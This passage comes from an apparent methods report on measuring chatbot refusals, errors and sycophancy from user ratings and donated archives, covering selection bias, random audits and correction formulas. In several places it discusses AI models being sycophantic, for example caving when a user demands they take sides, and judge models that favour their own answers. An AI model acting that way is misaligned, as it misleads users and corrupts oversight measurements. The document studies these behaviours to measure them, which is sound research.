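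Marlin and colleagues tested the assumption on LaunchCast, an online radio service run by Yahoo, where listeners could rate each song from one to five. In 2006, they asked listeners how often they rated a song, depending on how much they liked it.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
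| Hate | 78% |

About 65% of the listeners also said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. People may not know their own habits well, so the researchers added a behavioural test. They gave each listener ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 and asked them to rate each one. Among 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs on that list, ratings of four or five were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs they had chosen to rate.

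In about 1,700 cases, someone rated a song in the study that they had already rated on the radio. The two ratings agreed well, so the listeners probably hadn't become stricter for the study. The difference therefore came from which songs got a rating. Part of it arose before listeners decided whether to rate a song, because LaunchCast played songs that suited each listener's earlier ratings.

Chatbot ratings may have gone through the same two filters, since people choose what to ask and then what to rate. If they also behave like the radio listeners, ratings will over-represent answers that delighted or annoyed them and leave out many that were adequate. Both kinds of rating take one click, but someone writing a report is busier than someone listening to the radio, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

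Donated archives have one advantage over LaunchCast's records. They still contain the text of unrated answers, so a coder can check which were refusals. But the coder can't recover what users thought of those answers.

### What ratings alone cannot settle

Suppose coders read all 1,150 thumbs-down answers in the first study of refusals and none of the other 98,850. They learn that 0.2% of all answers are refusals with a thumbs-down and that 0.95% are other answers with a thumbs-down. They need three numbers, *p*, *r*₁ and *r*₀, but have only two facts. Every row of this table fits both facts:

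| True share of refusals | Chance of a thumbs-down on a refusal | Chance of a thumbs-down on another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.97% |
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.06% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.19% |

No statistical method can show which of these rows is correct without outside information. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, had the same problem when they tried to estimate the share of good answers from thumbs ratings. They used answers from a public dataset that GPT-4 had already scored, so they knew that about 62% were good by that standard. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and simulated users who rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones, with a different ratio in each topic.

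Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting the topics by their true size raised the estimate to 38%, which was still far too low because users were more likely to rate bad answers even within a topic. One of the more complex models gave an interval from 33% to 40%. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, that model's interval never contained the true value.

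One model did much better, with an estimate of 55% and an interval from 38% to 72%. Its starting assumption was that users typically rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. The simulated users rated 7% of good answers on average, ranging from 2% to 12% depending on the topic, so the assumption suited them unusually well. The authors argue that any company can get such values from its own feedback records. But those records show thumbs-up ratings as a share of all answers, and a company would have to know how many answers were good to convert that into a share of good answers.

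The second assumption is also risky for sycophancy. If users rate flattering answers more often than candid ones because they enjoy flattery, correcting as if bad answers attracted more ratings will move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a working system in which 34% of the ratings indicated good quality, while the corrected figure was 83%. The example comes from their own earlier filing on the method, and the 83% is an estimate, so the example is weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

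### Rising rates in rated Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* also tracks the monthly share of potentially distorting conversations among its rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, which makes it a real counterpart to the year-on-year example above. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period.

The share that the classifier flagged as moderate or severe rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also became more common over the summer, then less common towards the end of the year. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a change caused only by a new model should have appeared more abruptly.

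The researchers found that the six subject areas with the highest rates made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rates also rose within those areas, so a shift toward riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase. Signs that users were vulnerable also became more common. Users' lives may have become harder, although the researchers doubt it. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

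The researchers suggest how the last of these could happen. As models improve, people click thumbs-down less often for failures at basic tasks, so a larger share of the conversations left in the sample are about personal matters. In the formula, *r*₀ falls while *p* and *r*₁ stay the same. Checking each subject area separately doesn't rule this out, because *r*₀ can fall within relationship advice as easily as across the whole sample.

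This effect is limited because the sample includes thumbs-up as well as thumbs-down. In October 2024, only about a quarter of Claude's ratings were thumbs-down. Suppose 4% of conversations about relationships are risky, and users rate 1% of both the risky and the other conversations. If every thumbs-down on the other conversations disappeared and thumbs-up held steady, users would rate about 0.75% of those conversations, and the share of rated conversations that are risky would rise from 4% to 5.3%. Fewer complaints alone could therefore raise a low rate by about a third. A larger increase would need another cause, such as fewer thumbs-up on ordinary conversations, more ratings on risky ones, different users or a change in Claude.

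New users are a plausible cause, because they can change an average even if nobody changes their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. People's messages became more complex, and the chatbot seemed to complete more of their tasks. But these changes were about three times as large across all users as within individual histories, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The study didn't look at ratings, but new users could shift those averages too. Suppose 100 people rate conversations in 2024, and 4% of the conversations they rate are risky. In 2025, another 100 people join who rate just as often, and 8% of their rated conversations are risky. The combined share rises to 6%, although the first group's share is still 4%.

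*Who's in Charge?* is good evidence that rated conversations changed, and the researchers don't attribute the change to any one cause. It can't establish that Claude's conversations in general became riskier, because the analysis has no random sample from 2024 for comparison. Unlike a collection of rated conversations, each donated archive follows one person, so a team can see whether the share of risky conversations rises within donors or only when new donors enter the data. Archives also contain the unrated answers, so a team would notice if donors had started to rate less.

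### Who becomes a donor

Donation is another stage of selection, and it multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose 5% of answers are sycophantic, and a sycophantic answer is 1.5 times as likely as any other to belong to someone who donates their archive. The odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1.5 to 19, so 7.3% of the donated answers are sycophantic. If these donors give a thumbs-down to sycophantic answers a quarter as often as to others, sycophantic answers receive 1.9% of the thumbs-down ratings. Without selective donation, they would receive 1.3%. The two biases partly cancel here, but in another study they could just as well push the estimate in the same direction.

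Selection in the InVivoGPT dataset began with recruitment. Karnam and colleagues found 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and required each to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of the more than 2.6 million users recorded in WildChat would have qualified, or about one in 3,200, although the same person can be counted several times in WildChat. Of the InVivoGPT donors, 63% were under 35, 61% were men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT.

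Requiring a minimum number of conversations excludes people who tried ChatGPT and gave up, perhaps because it kept refusing their requests. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users get refusals in 10% of their answers, and the other 800 in 2%. The average rate is 3.6%. If the minimum is 100 conversations, and only 50 of the 200 reach it compared with 480 of the 800, the average among those who qualify is 2.8%. The study would underestimate refusals even if it didn't use ratings.

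Karnam and colleagues paid donors $5 for their conversations and another $1 for an optional ratings file. The extra dollar may persuade only some donors. If 180 of 300 donors supplied the file, any rating propensity would describe only those 180. The team should treat the other 120 as unknown, because counting them as people who never rate would make ratings look rarer than they are.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, published in October 2026, reports the number of people at each stage of recruitment. The researchers collected ChatGPT histories from Prolific users in the winter of 2026. In the summer, they asked the same people for their Prolific records to see how often the participants had used ChatGPT to complete paid studies.

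| Stage | People | Share of the row above | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both screening questions | 4,600 | | 100% |
| Used ChatGPT weekly and had had an account for at least a month | 2,884 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Completed the first study and donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Uploaded their Prolific record in the follow-up | 425 | 55.4% | 9.2% |
| Had at least one usable record | 408 | 96.0% | 8.9% |

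The 27% donation rate given earlier counts only eligible people. Among everyone who answered the screening questions, the rate was 17%, and both figures leave out people who saw the invitation and ignored it. The 55% rate is for a later request for Prolific records, made to people who had already agreed to donate once. One sentence in the appendix calls the 425 uploads ChatGPT histories, but the main text makes clear that they were Prolific records. Quoting 55% as the donation rate for chatbot histories would give about twice the correct 27% rate.

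The researchers compared the 425 people who uploaded their records with the 342 who didn't. Both groups had a median of about one conversation every four days, and they differed little in age, gender, ethnicity and country. That is reassuring about the follow-up, but all 767 had donated their ChatGPT histories, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from the 2,117 eligible people who didn't donate. Most of the loss occurred at the donation stage.

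*The Rise of AI Companions* compares Character.AI users who donated their chats with those who didn't. Of 1,131 survey participants, 237 (21%) donated. The odds of donating were about 1.5 times as high for single people as for others, after adjustment for age, well-being and several other characteristics. Donors also tended to confide in the chatbot. If people who confide in a chatbot receive more validation from it, donated chats will contain more sycophancy than the average user sees. ChatGPT donors may differ from non-donors in different ways than Character.AI donors do.

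People are much more willing to share a conversation that they had for a study. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 205 Swiss residents used a chatbot and then decided whether to donate their data for open-source AI development, and 91.7% agreed. Neither a label describing how the data would be used nor a page of detailed consent settings changed the rate. Many participants didn't regard their anonymized questions as personal, but few people could say the same of three years of ChatGPT history. Participants who had the settings also often limited what the researchers could use, for what purpose and for how long, so a high donation rate can still leave gaps in the data.

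An archive also covers only one service. Of the 408 people in the last row of the table, 312 (76%) used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. If ChatGPT refuses a request and the user takes it to Gemini, the ChatGPT archive contains the refusal but not the Gemini conversation.

### Heavy raters

A few people who rate many answers can distort the total, even if nobody rates one kind of answer more often than another. Suppose ten donors each have 2,000 answers, and each donor is as likely to rate a refusal as any other answer. One of them, a crime novelist, gets many refusals and rates many answers.

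| | Novelist | Each of the nine others | All ten donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Refusals | 400 (20%) | 100 (5%) | 1,300 (6.5%) |
| Rating propensity | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Rated answers | 200 | 20 | 380 |
| Rated refusals | 40 | 1 | 49 |
| Refusals as a share of rated answers | 20% | 5% | 12.9% |

The pooled rate is 12.9%, about twice the true share, because the novelist has a tenth of the answers but more than half of the ratings. Averaging the ten donors' rates instead gives the true share, (20% + 9 × 5%) / 10 = 6.5%. In Little and Rubin's terms, these ratings are missing at random once the researcher knows whose they are.

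The average per person isn't always the better figure. Suppose the novelist had 20,000 answers, of which 4,000 were refusals, and rated 1% of them, as everyone else did. The ratings would look the same, with 200 from the novelist and 40 of those on refusals. But the ten donors would now have 38,000 answers, including 4,900 refusals, and the true share of refusals would be 12.9%. The pooled rate would match the share among all answers, while 6.5% would describe the average donor. Researchers have to state which of the two they are estimating, and they need the number of answers per donor as well as the number of ratings. Hicke and Tomlinson chose the average per person, averaging each user's conversations within a day, then across the user's active days, and then across users.

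Averaging across donors also doesn't help if each donor is more likely to rate refusals than other answers. If all ten donors had a true refusal rate of 5% and were four times as likely to give a thumbs-down to a refusal as to another answer, refusals would make up about 17.4% of each donor's thumbs-down ratings, and the average would be the same.

Averages per person are also unstable when people rate very little. A donor with a single rating has a rate of either 0% or 100%, and a donor with none drops out of the calculation. Both cases would be common if donors rated 0.6% of answers, as Google's developers did. A donor with 300 answers would then have about a one-in-six chance of having rated none.

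Heavy raters also make the results less certain than the number of ratings suggests. A standard measure of this is the square of the total number of ratings, divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's ratings:

effective number of raters = 380² / (200² + 9 × 20²) ≈ 3.3

The pooled rate is therefore about as sensitive to individual raters as if only three or four people had contributed equally. Leaving out the novelist would reduce it from 12.9% to 5%. A margin of error calculated as if the 380 ratings were independent would not reflect this sensitivity.

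Donated histories can be just as lopsided in practice. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the 712,930 Prolific submissions, and 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Without those 21 people, the rate fell to 0.4%. The drop shows how much of a pooled rate can come from 5% of donors, but the lower figure isn't a better estimate, because the researchers chose those workers for having the most assisted submissions. To allow for this concentration, the researchers calculated the 95% interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of workers, with all their submissions, instead of samples of single submissions. The interval for the 1% rate ran from 0.72% to 1.32%. The same method would leave the novelist out of about 35% of the samples, and the interval would be wide enough to show how much the result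 depended on one person.

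## Correcting the estimates with a random audit

### The audit step by step

Ratings alone leave researchers one number short, and they can only supply it by reading answers that nobody rated, regenerated or complained about. An audit does this with random samples, which let a team work back from a few hundred coded answers to the whole archive. It has six steps:

1. Define the target behaviour and the set of answers the study covers.
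2. Split the answers into those with a trace and those without.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Code the sampled answers without seeing the traces.
5. Have two people code some of the same answers, and measure how well they agree.
6. Multiply the rate in each sample by the size of its group, and add the results.

The definition has to cover difficult cases before coding starts. For errors, a team might decide to judge each answer by what was true on the day the model gave it. Sycophancy needs more rules. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses seven for sycophancy and three for how the model treats the user's feelings and choices. In its running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model answers that nothing proves this, and the user replies, "I need you to take my side." If the model then calls the delay deliberate, it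 breaks a rule. If the user instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its answer. Sympathy for the user's frustration breaks no rule in either case. Coders need the earlier conversation because the last answer alone doesn't show why the model changed its position.

Before splitting the answers, the team has to decide which actions count. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shouldn't go in the same group. A regeneration belongs to the answer the user replaced, not to the new one. If the archive links a rating only to a conversation, the team can put every answer the rating might refer to in a third group and sample that group separately.

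Whoever prepares the samples for coding should shuffle them together and remove anything that reveals a trace, including the alternative versions and the user's later messages. A coder who sees "No, that's the Saturday time" will look harder for an error in the answer above it.

### A worked case

Suppose an archive contains 20,000 answers, of which 400 carry a trace. Coders read 200 of these and 400 of the others.

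| | With a trace | Without a trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the archive | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Answers sampled | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Errors found | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Error rate in the sample | 30% | 4% | |
| Estimated errors in the archive | 120 | 784 | 904 |

The estimate is 904 errors, or 4.5% of all answers. The raw error rate in the sample, 76 in 600 or 12.7%, can't be applied to all answers because the team deliberately and heavily oversampled answers with traces.

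The positive predictive value of a trace is 30%, and its sensitivity is 120 / 904, or about 13%. A study that counted only confirmed errors with a trace would put the error rate at 0.6%, less than a seventh of the estimate.

The 95% interval for the error rate is about 2.6% to 6.4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 16 errors found among sampled answers without a trace, since each of those answers represents 49 in the archive. Sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason and could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. Narrowing the error rate's interval to ±1 percentage point would require a sample of about 1,400 answers without a trace.

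If the team had only wanted the error rate, it could have drawn 600 answers at random from the whole archive, which would have given a slightly narrower interval of about 2.9% to 6.2%. But that sample would have contained only about 12 answers with a trace, too few for a useful estimate of the positive predictive value.

Coders' mistakes matter most in the group without traces, where wrongly flagging four correct answers adds 196 errors to the estimate, or about one percentage point. Someone should recheck every flagged answer in this group against a reliable source. They should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged answers, because rechecking the flagged ones can only lower the count and can't find errors the coders missed.

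The rate at which two coders agree can hide this problem. Suppose each coder flags 16 of the 400 answers without a trace, but only eight are the same. They agree on 384 answers, or 96%, yet kappa is only 0.48, because two people who each flag 4% of answers at random would agree about 92% of the time. The team should report kappa for each group and the number of answers both coders flagged.

The interval above also treats the answers as independent, which they aren't if some donors get many more errors than others. Suppose the 400 answers without a trace come from 40 donors, ten each, and errors in the same donor's answers have a correlation of 0.05. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the interval widens to about 2.2% to 6.8%. With real data, the team can estimate the interval's width by repeatedly resampling whole donors, as in the study of Prolific workers.

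A sample of 400 is too small for very rare behaviours. *Who's in Charge?* reports that severe potential for distorted beliefs occurs in fewer than one in a thousand of Claude's conversations. At one in a thousand, a random sample of 400 would contain no cases about two times out of three. Finding none wouldn't rule out a rate as high as 0.75%. For such behaviours, a team can use software to flag likely cases, treat the flagged answers as another group, and sample that group heavily. The team still needs a random sample of the rest.

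### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Coding 600 answers takes time, so a team may want to audit once and then estimate later error rates from the traces alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction is a formula for this, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The formula uses the traces' sensitivity and their specificity, which is the share of correct answers without a trace.

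Answers with a trace consist of errors that users reacted to and correct answers that they reacted to anyway:

trace rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (trace rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the worked case, users left a trace on 280 of the 19,096 correct answers, or 1.47%, so specificity is 98.53%. With sensitivity at 13.27% and a trace rate of 2%, the formula gives (2% − 1.47%) / (13.27% − 1.47%), or 4.5%. This result is guaranteed because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same archive. The correction saves work only when the team applies it to other answers.

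Suppose the next batch has the same error rate of 4.5%, but users have become twice as likely to react to an error, perhaps because the chatbot now shows sources they can check. Sensitivity doubles, and the trace rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. With the old calibration, the formula gives an error rate of 9.6%, so the researcher wrongly reports that errors have more than doubled.

The correction is this fragile because it divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test no better than guessing. J is about 0.12 for the traces in the worked case, so the formula multiplies every change in the trace rate by 8.5. If a larger thumbs-down button made people twice as likely to leave a trace on every answer, right or wrong, the trace rate would be 4% and the corrected error rate about 21%. If the company hid the retry button in a menu and the trace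 rate fell to 1.4%, the corrected rate would be −0.6%. Because a negative rate is impossible, the researcher would know that the calibration no longer fits, but a result of 9.6% looks believable.

Reading more answers with traces wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Compare the batch in which sensitivity doubled with one in which the errors themselves doubled:

| | Sensitivity doubles | Errors double |
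|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Trace rate | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Errors among answers with a trace | 46% | 47% |
| Errors among answers without a trace | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The two cases differ only in the last row. In a new sample of 400 answers without a trace, the team would expect about 14 errors in one and 32 in the other.

The correction also needs a large calibration sample. Edwards and colleagues apply it to an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

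Reusing a judge's calibration for a different model can make an estimate worse, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a third model, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one calibration for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09), so each model needed its own calibration. With separate calibrations, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

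Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Traces are likely to be less stable than a judge model because they depend on button layout and what users know. Each model version, interface and user group therefore needs its own audit, including a sample of answers without a trace. A team that can't do these audits should report the trace rate without converting it into an error rate.

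### When weighting helps

The audit already uses a simple form of inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each observed case by the number of cases it represents. The team read half of the answers with a trace, so each one it read counts twice. It read one in 49 of the others, so each of those it read counts 49 times. The weighted total is 60 × 2 + 16 × 49 = 904. These weights are reliable because the team chose the sampling probabilities itself.

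Researchers also use the method when users decide what to rate, but the researchers then have to estimate each answer's probability of being rated. Suppose an archive has 10,000 answers about coding and 10,000 about cooking. Users rate 2% of the coding answers, and 90% of those ratings are thumbs-up. They rate 0.5% of the cooking answers, and 60% of those ratings are thumbs-up. Of all 250 ratings, 84% are thumbs-up. Counting each coding rating 50 times and each cooking rating 200 times lowers the figure to 75%, the average of the two topics' rates.

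Weighting by topic corrects the mix of topics, but it doesn't correct for users who rate cooking answers mainly when the meal turns out badly. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, a habit like this left the topic-weighted estimate far too low.

Edwards and colleagues' HIV survey had the same limitation. Nineteen of the 244 women refused the test. Weighting by four recorded characteristics, including age and education, raised the share of positive tests from 5.3% to 5.4%. But if some women refused because they already knew they had HIV, the weighting would not have corrected for it.

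Estimated weights can also become very large. If donors rated only one of 5,000 answers about health, that rating counts 5,000 times, and if they rated none, no rating can represent the topic. Recommender system researchers have the same problem. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on accurate propensities and that the weights cause high variance.

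Weighting is therefore most useful when the chance of a rating depends mainly on recorded facts such as topic, device or donor, and when every group has a reasonable number of ratings. A team rarely needs weighting to measure errors and refusals in a donated archive, because the team can read the unrated answers. Weighting matters more for users' opinions and for differences between donors and non-donors, which a team can't learn from the text of the answers.

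### When only bounds are defensible

Sometimes the answers without traces are unavailable, as they might be if a company released only the conversations that users rated. Suppose coders know that 2% of 20,000 answers carry a trace and that 30% of those are wrong, but they haven't seen the rest. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if all the unseen answers are correct, to 98.6%, if they are all wrong. The data alone can't narrow this range, whose width equals the share of unseen answers.

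In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) faced a similar problem early in the pandemic, when New York had tested 1.7% of its population. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, since most people needed symptoms or contact with a case to get a test. Under that assumption, and allowing for some false negatives, the infection rate on 6 April could still have been anywhere from 0.8% to 64.5%.

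Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, narrows such ranges by limiting how selective the testing was. He uses the odds ratio κ, which here is the odds that an error gets a trace divided by the odds that a correct answer gets one. If τ is the share of answers with a trace and γ is the share of those that are wrong, and if the coders make no mistakes, then

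error rate = γ × (1 + (κ − 1) × τ × (1 − γ)) / (κ × (1 − γ) + γ)

In the worked case, κ is 10.3, which gives 4.5%. Without the audit, a team would not know κ but might be willing to assume limits on its value.

| Assumption | Range for the error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 98.6% |
| Answers without a trace are wrong no more often than those with one (κ is at least 1) | 0.6% to 30% |
| κ is at least 3 | 0.6% to 12.9% |
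| κ is between 5 and 20 | 2.7% to 8.3% |

The last row appears almost as precise as the audit only because it assumes that κ is at least 1. That assumption is reasonable for refusals and for errors that people can easily spot, but it is unsafe for sycophancy, where κ may be below 1 and the true rate may be higher than the rate among answers with a thumbs-down.

Bounds also help with gaps in an archive. If two exports show that a donor deleted conversations containing 5% of the chatbot's answers, and 4.5% of the remaining answers are wrong, the error rate for the full history is between 4.3% and 9.3%.

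Software may narrow the range left by missing opinions. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) used language models to estimate customers' satisfaction from customer-service dialogues, some of which had no rating. They used the estimates to rule out values that wouldn't fit the data, not to fill in the missing ratings, and the ranges became about 89% narrower. The method requires that, among customers with the same true opinion, the model's estimate is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. Chatbot users might not meet this condition. Of two equally annoyed people, the one who writes an angry reply may also be more likely to click thumbs-down, and a model that reads the reply will give that person a lower score.

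### Comparisons within a person

Some differences in rating habits cancel out when researchers compare each donor with themselves. For example, one donor might leave a trace on 20% of errors and another on 4%, while the model's error rate stays at 5% for both.

| | January answers | January errors with a trace | June answers | June errors with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent rater | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 5 |
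| Infrequent rater | 1,000 | 2 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Both | 2,000 | 12 | 2,000 | 8 |

The total falls by a third because the frequent rater used the chatbot less in June. Each donor's rate stays the same, at 10 per 1,000 answers for the frequent rater and 2 per 1,000 for the other, which correctly shows no change in the model.

Comparing each donor's earlier and later chats works only if the donor's habits stay the same. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have become better at spotting its mistakes, or may have stopped complaining about them. A new button changes everyone's habits at once, so the team could mistake its effect for a change in the model. If the button appeared only on the website, donors who use the phone app can serve as a comparison group. Otherwise, the team needs audits from before and after the button was added.

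### Asking the donors

Donors may remember why they regenerated an answer or gave it a thumbs-down. An interviewer can show them a few answers from their export, with the surrounding conversation, and ask what they did next and why. For a regeneration, the interviewer can use the reasons in the coding scheme described earlier as a checklist, but the donor should answer in their own words before seeing it.

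Donors should also see some sampled answers without a trace, which helps separate errors that nobody noticed from errors that people noticed and ignored. Suppose donors say they had noticed 45 of the 60 errors with a trace and 4 of the 16 without one. Weighting these counts back to the archive gives 45 × 2 + 4 × 49 = 286 noticed errors out of 904, or 32%. Users left a trace on 90 of those 286, or 31%. Another 30 errors have a trace although the user noticed nothing wrong, perhaps because they wanted a shorter answer. The 32% estimate depends heavily on the four noticed errors without a trace, so a real study would need more interviews.

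An interviewer who begins with "Did you notice that this was wrong?" will get too many people saying yes. It is better to ask first what the donor thought of the answer at the time, and to reveal the coders' verdict only at the end, if at all. Memories of a single click probably fade within days, so recent answers are the best to ask about, and donors must be allowed to say "I don't remember."

The team has to plan for interviews before it collects any archives. If it keeps no link between donors and their files, as in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, it can't go back to a donor with questions. A compromise is to show the questions during the donation, on the donor's computer, and store only the replies and the codes for the answers they refer to.

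### Automatic coders

A language model can code all 20,000 answers in a few hours, but the audit is still needed because the model makes mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge model that checked the work of AI agents for defects and caught only about 20% of them. In one test it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a defect rate from that result. Where the judge did flag defects, a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%.

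Even that range is only a rough illustration, because the 20% recall is measured over patterns of failure, while the correction requires recall over individual turns. The same mismatch can easily occur with chat archives. If 40% of conversations that contain an error have a trace somewhere, the share of wrong answers that have one may be different.

A judge can also look accurate because its mistakes cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether language models recommend items that don't exist in a catalogue. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the estimated rate by only four percentage points. Such a judge may be acceptable for estimating an overall rate, but not for picking out individual answers. When the researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the results for a film catalogue, three of the four corrected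 rates were below zero, because the specificity was estimated from only three examples.

The labellers in that study could see the automated judge's verdicts, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased their labels towards those verdicts. In an audit, coders should finish labelling before they see what the software decided.

A judge used to detect sycophancy may also be sycophantic itself, and so may fail to flag answers in which another model sides with users. Shi and colleagues also point out that language models tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. Suppose models A and B are each sycophantic in 10% of their answers, and the judge is closely related to A. The judge catches 40% of A's sycophantic answers but 80% of B's, and it wrongly flags 2% of each model's other answers.

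| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rate flagged by the judge | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Rate corrected with model B's calibration | 4.9% | 10% |

B seems about twice as sycophantic as A, and the correction makes the false difference slightly larger. A judge from another company may help, but not necessarily, since companies train their models in similar ways. Human coders should therefore label a random sample of answers from each model being compared.

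A judge's reasoning should be easy to check. Pulipaka and colleagues have their judge score the severity of sycophancy from 1 to 4, quote a supporting passage and give a short reason. The judge then names the broken rules in a separate pass and can't change the score. A coder can quickly see whether the quoted passage justifies the verdict.

Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ coped best with weak judges, although it also failed in some of his tests. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

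estimate = rate found by coders + λ × (judge's rate in the whole archive − judge's rate in the coded sample)

Suppose coders find errors in 5% of a simple random sample. The judge flags 7% of that sample and 8% of the whole archive, so the sample probably contains slightly too few errors. With λ at 0.5, the method adds half of that one-point difference to the coders' figure, giving an estimate of 5.5%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate returns to the coders' 5%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would magnify the judge's mistakes. However, each model needs its own human labels.

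### Judging a published study

These questions help a reader decide how far to trust a published rate based on traces:

- What is the denominator? In the worked case, 30% of the answers with a trace are wrong, but confirmed errors with a trace make up only 0.6% of all answers.
- What did the user rate, and what did the researchers analyse? A thumbs-down on one answer doesn't make the whole conversation a failure.
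- How did the researchers treat unrated answers? They should count them as missing, not as neutral or satisfactory.
- Did anyone code a random sample of answers without traces, and did the coders work without seeing the traces? The number of cases found in that sample matters more than the total number of answers coded.
- Did the buttons, the rating prompts or the export format change during the study? A sudden jump on one date suggests that they did, and a repeat of the test-account check can confirm a change in the export.
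- How many people supplied the traces, and does the margin of error allow for several traces from the same person? If leaving out one or two donors changes the result, the study says more about them than about the model.
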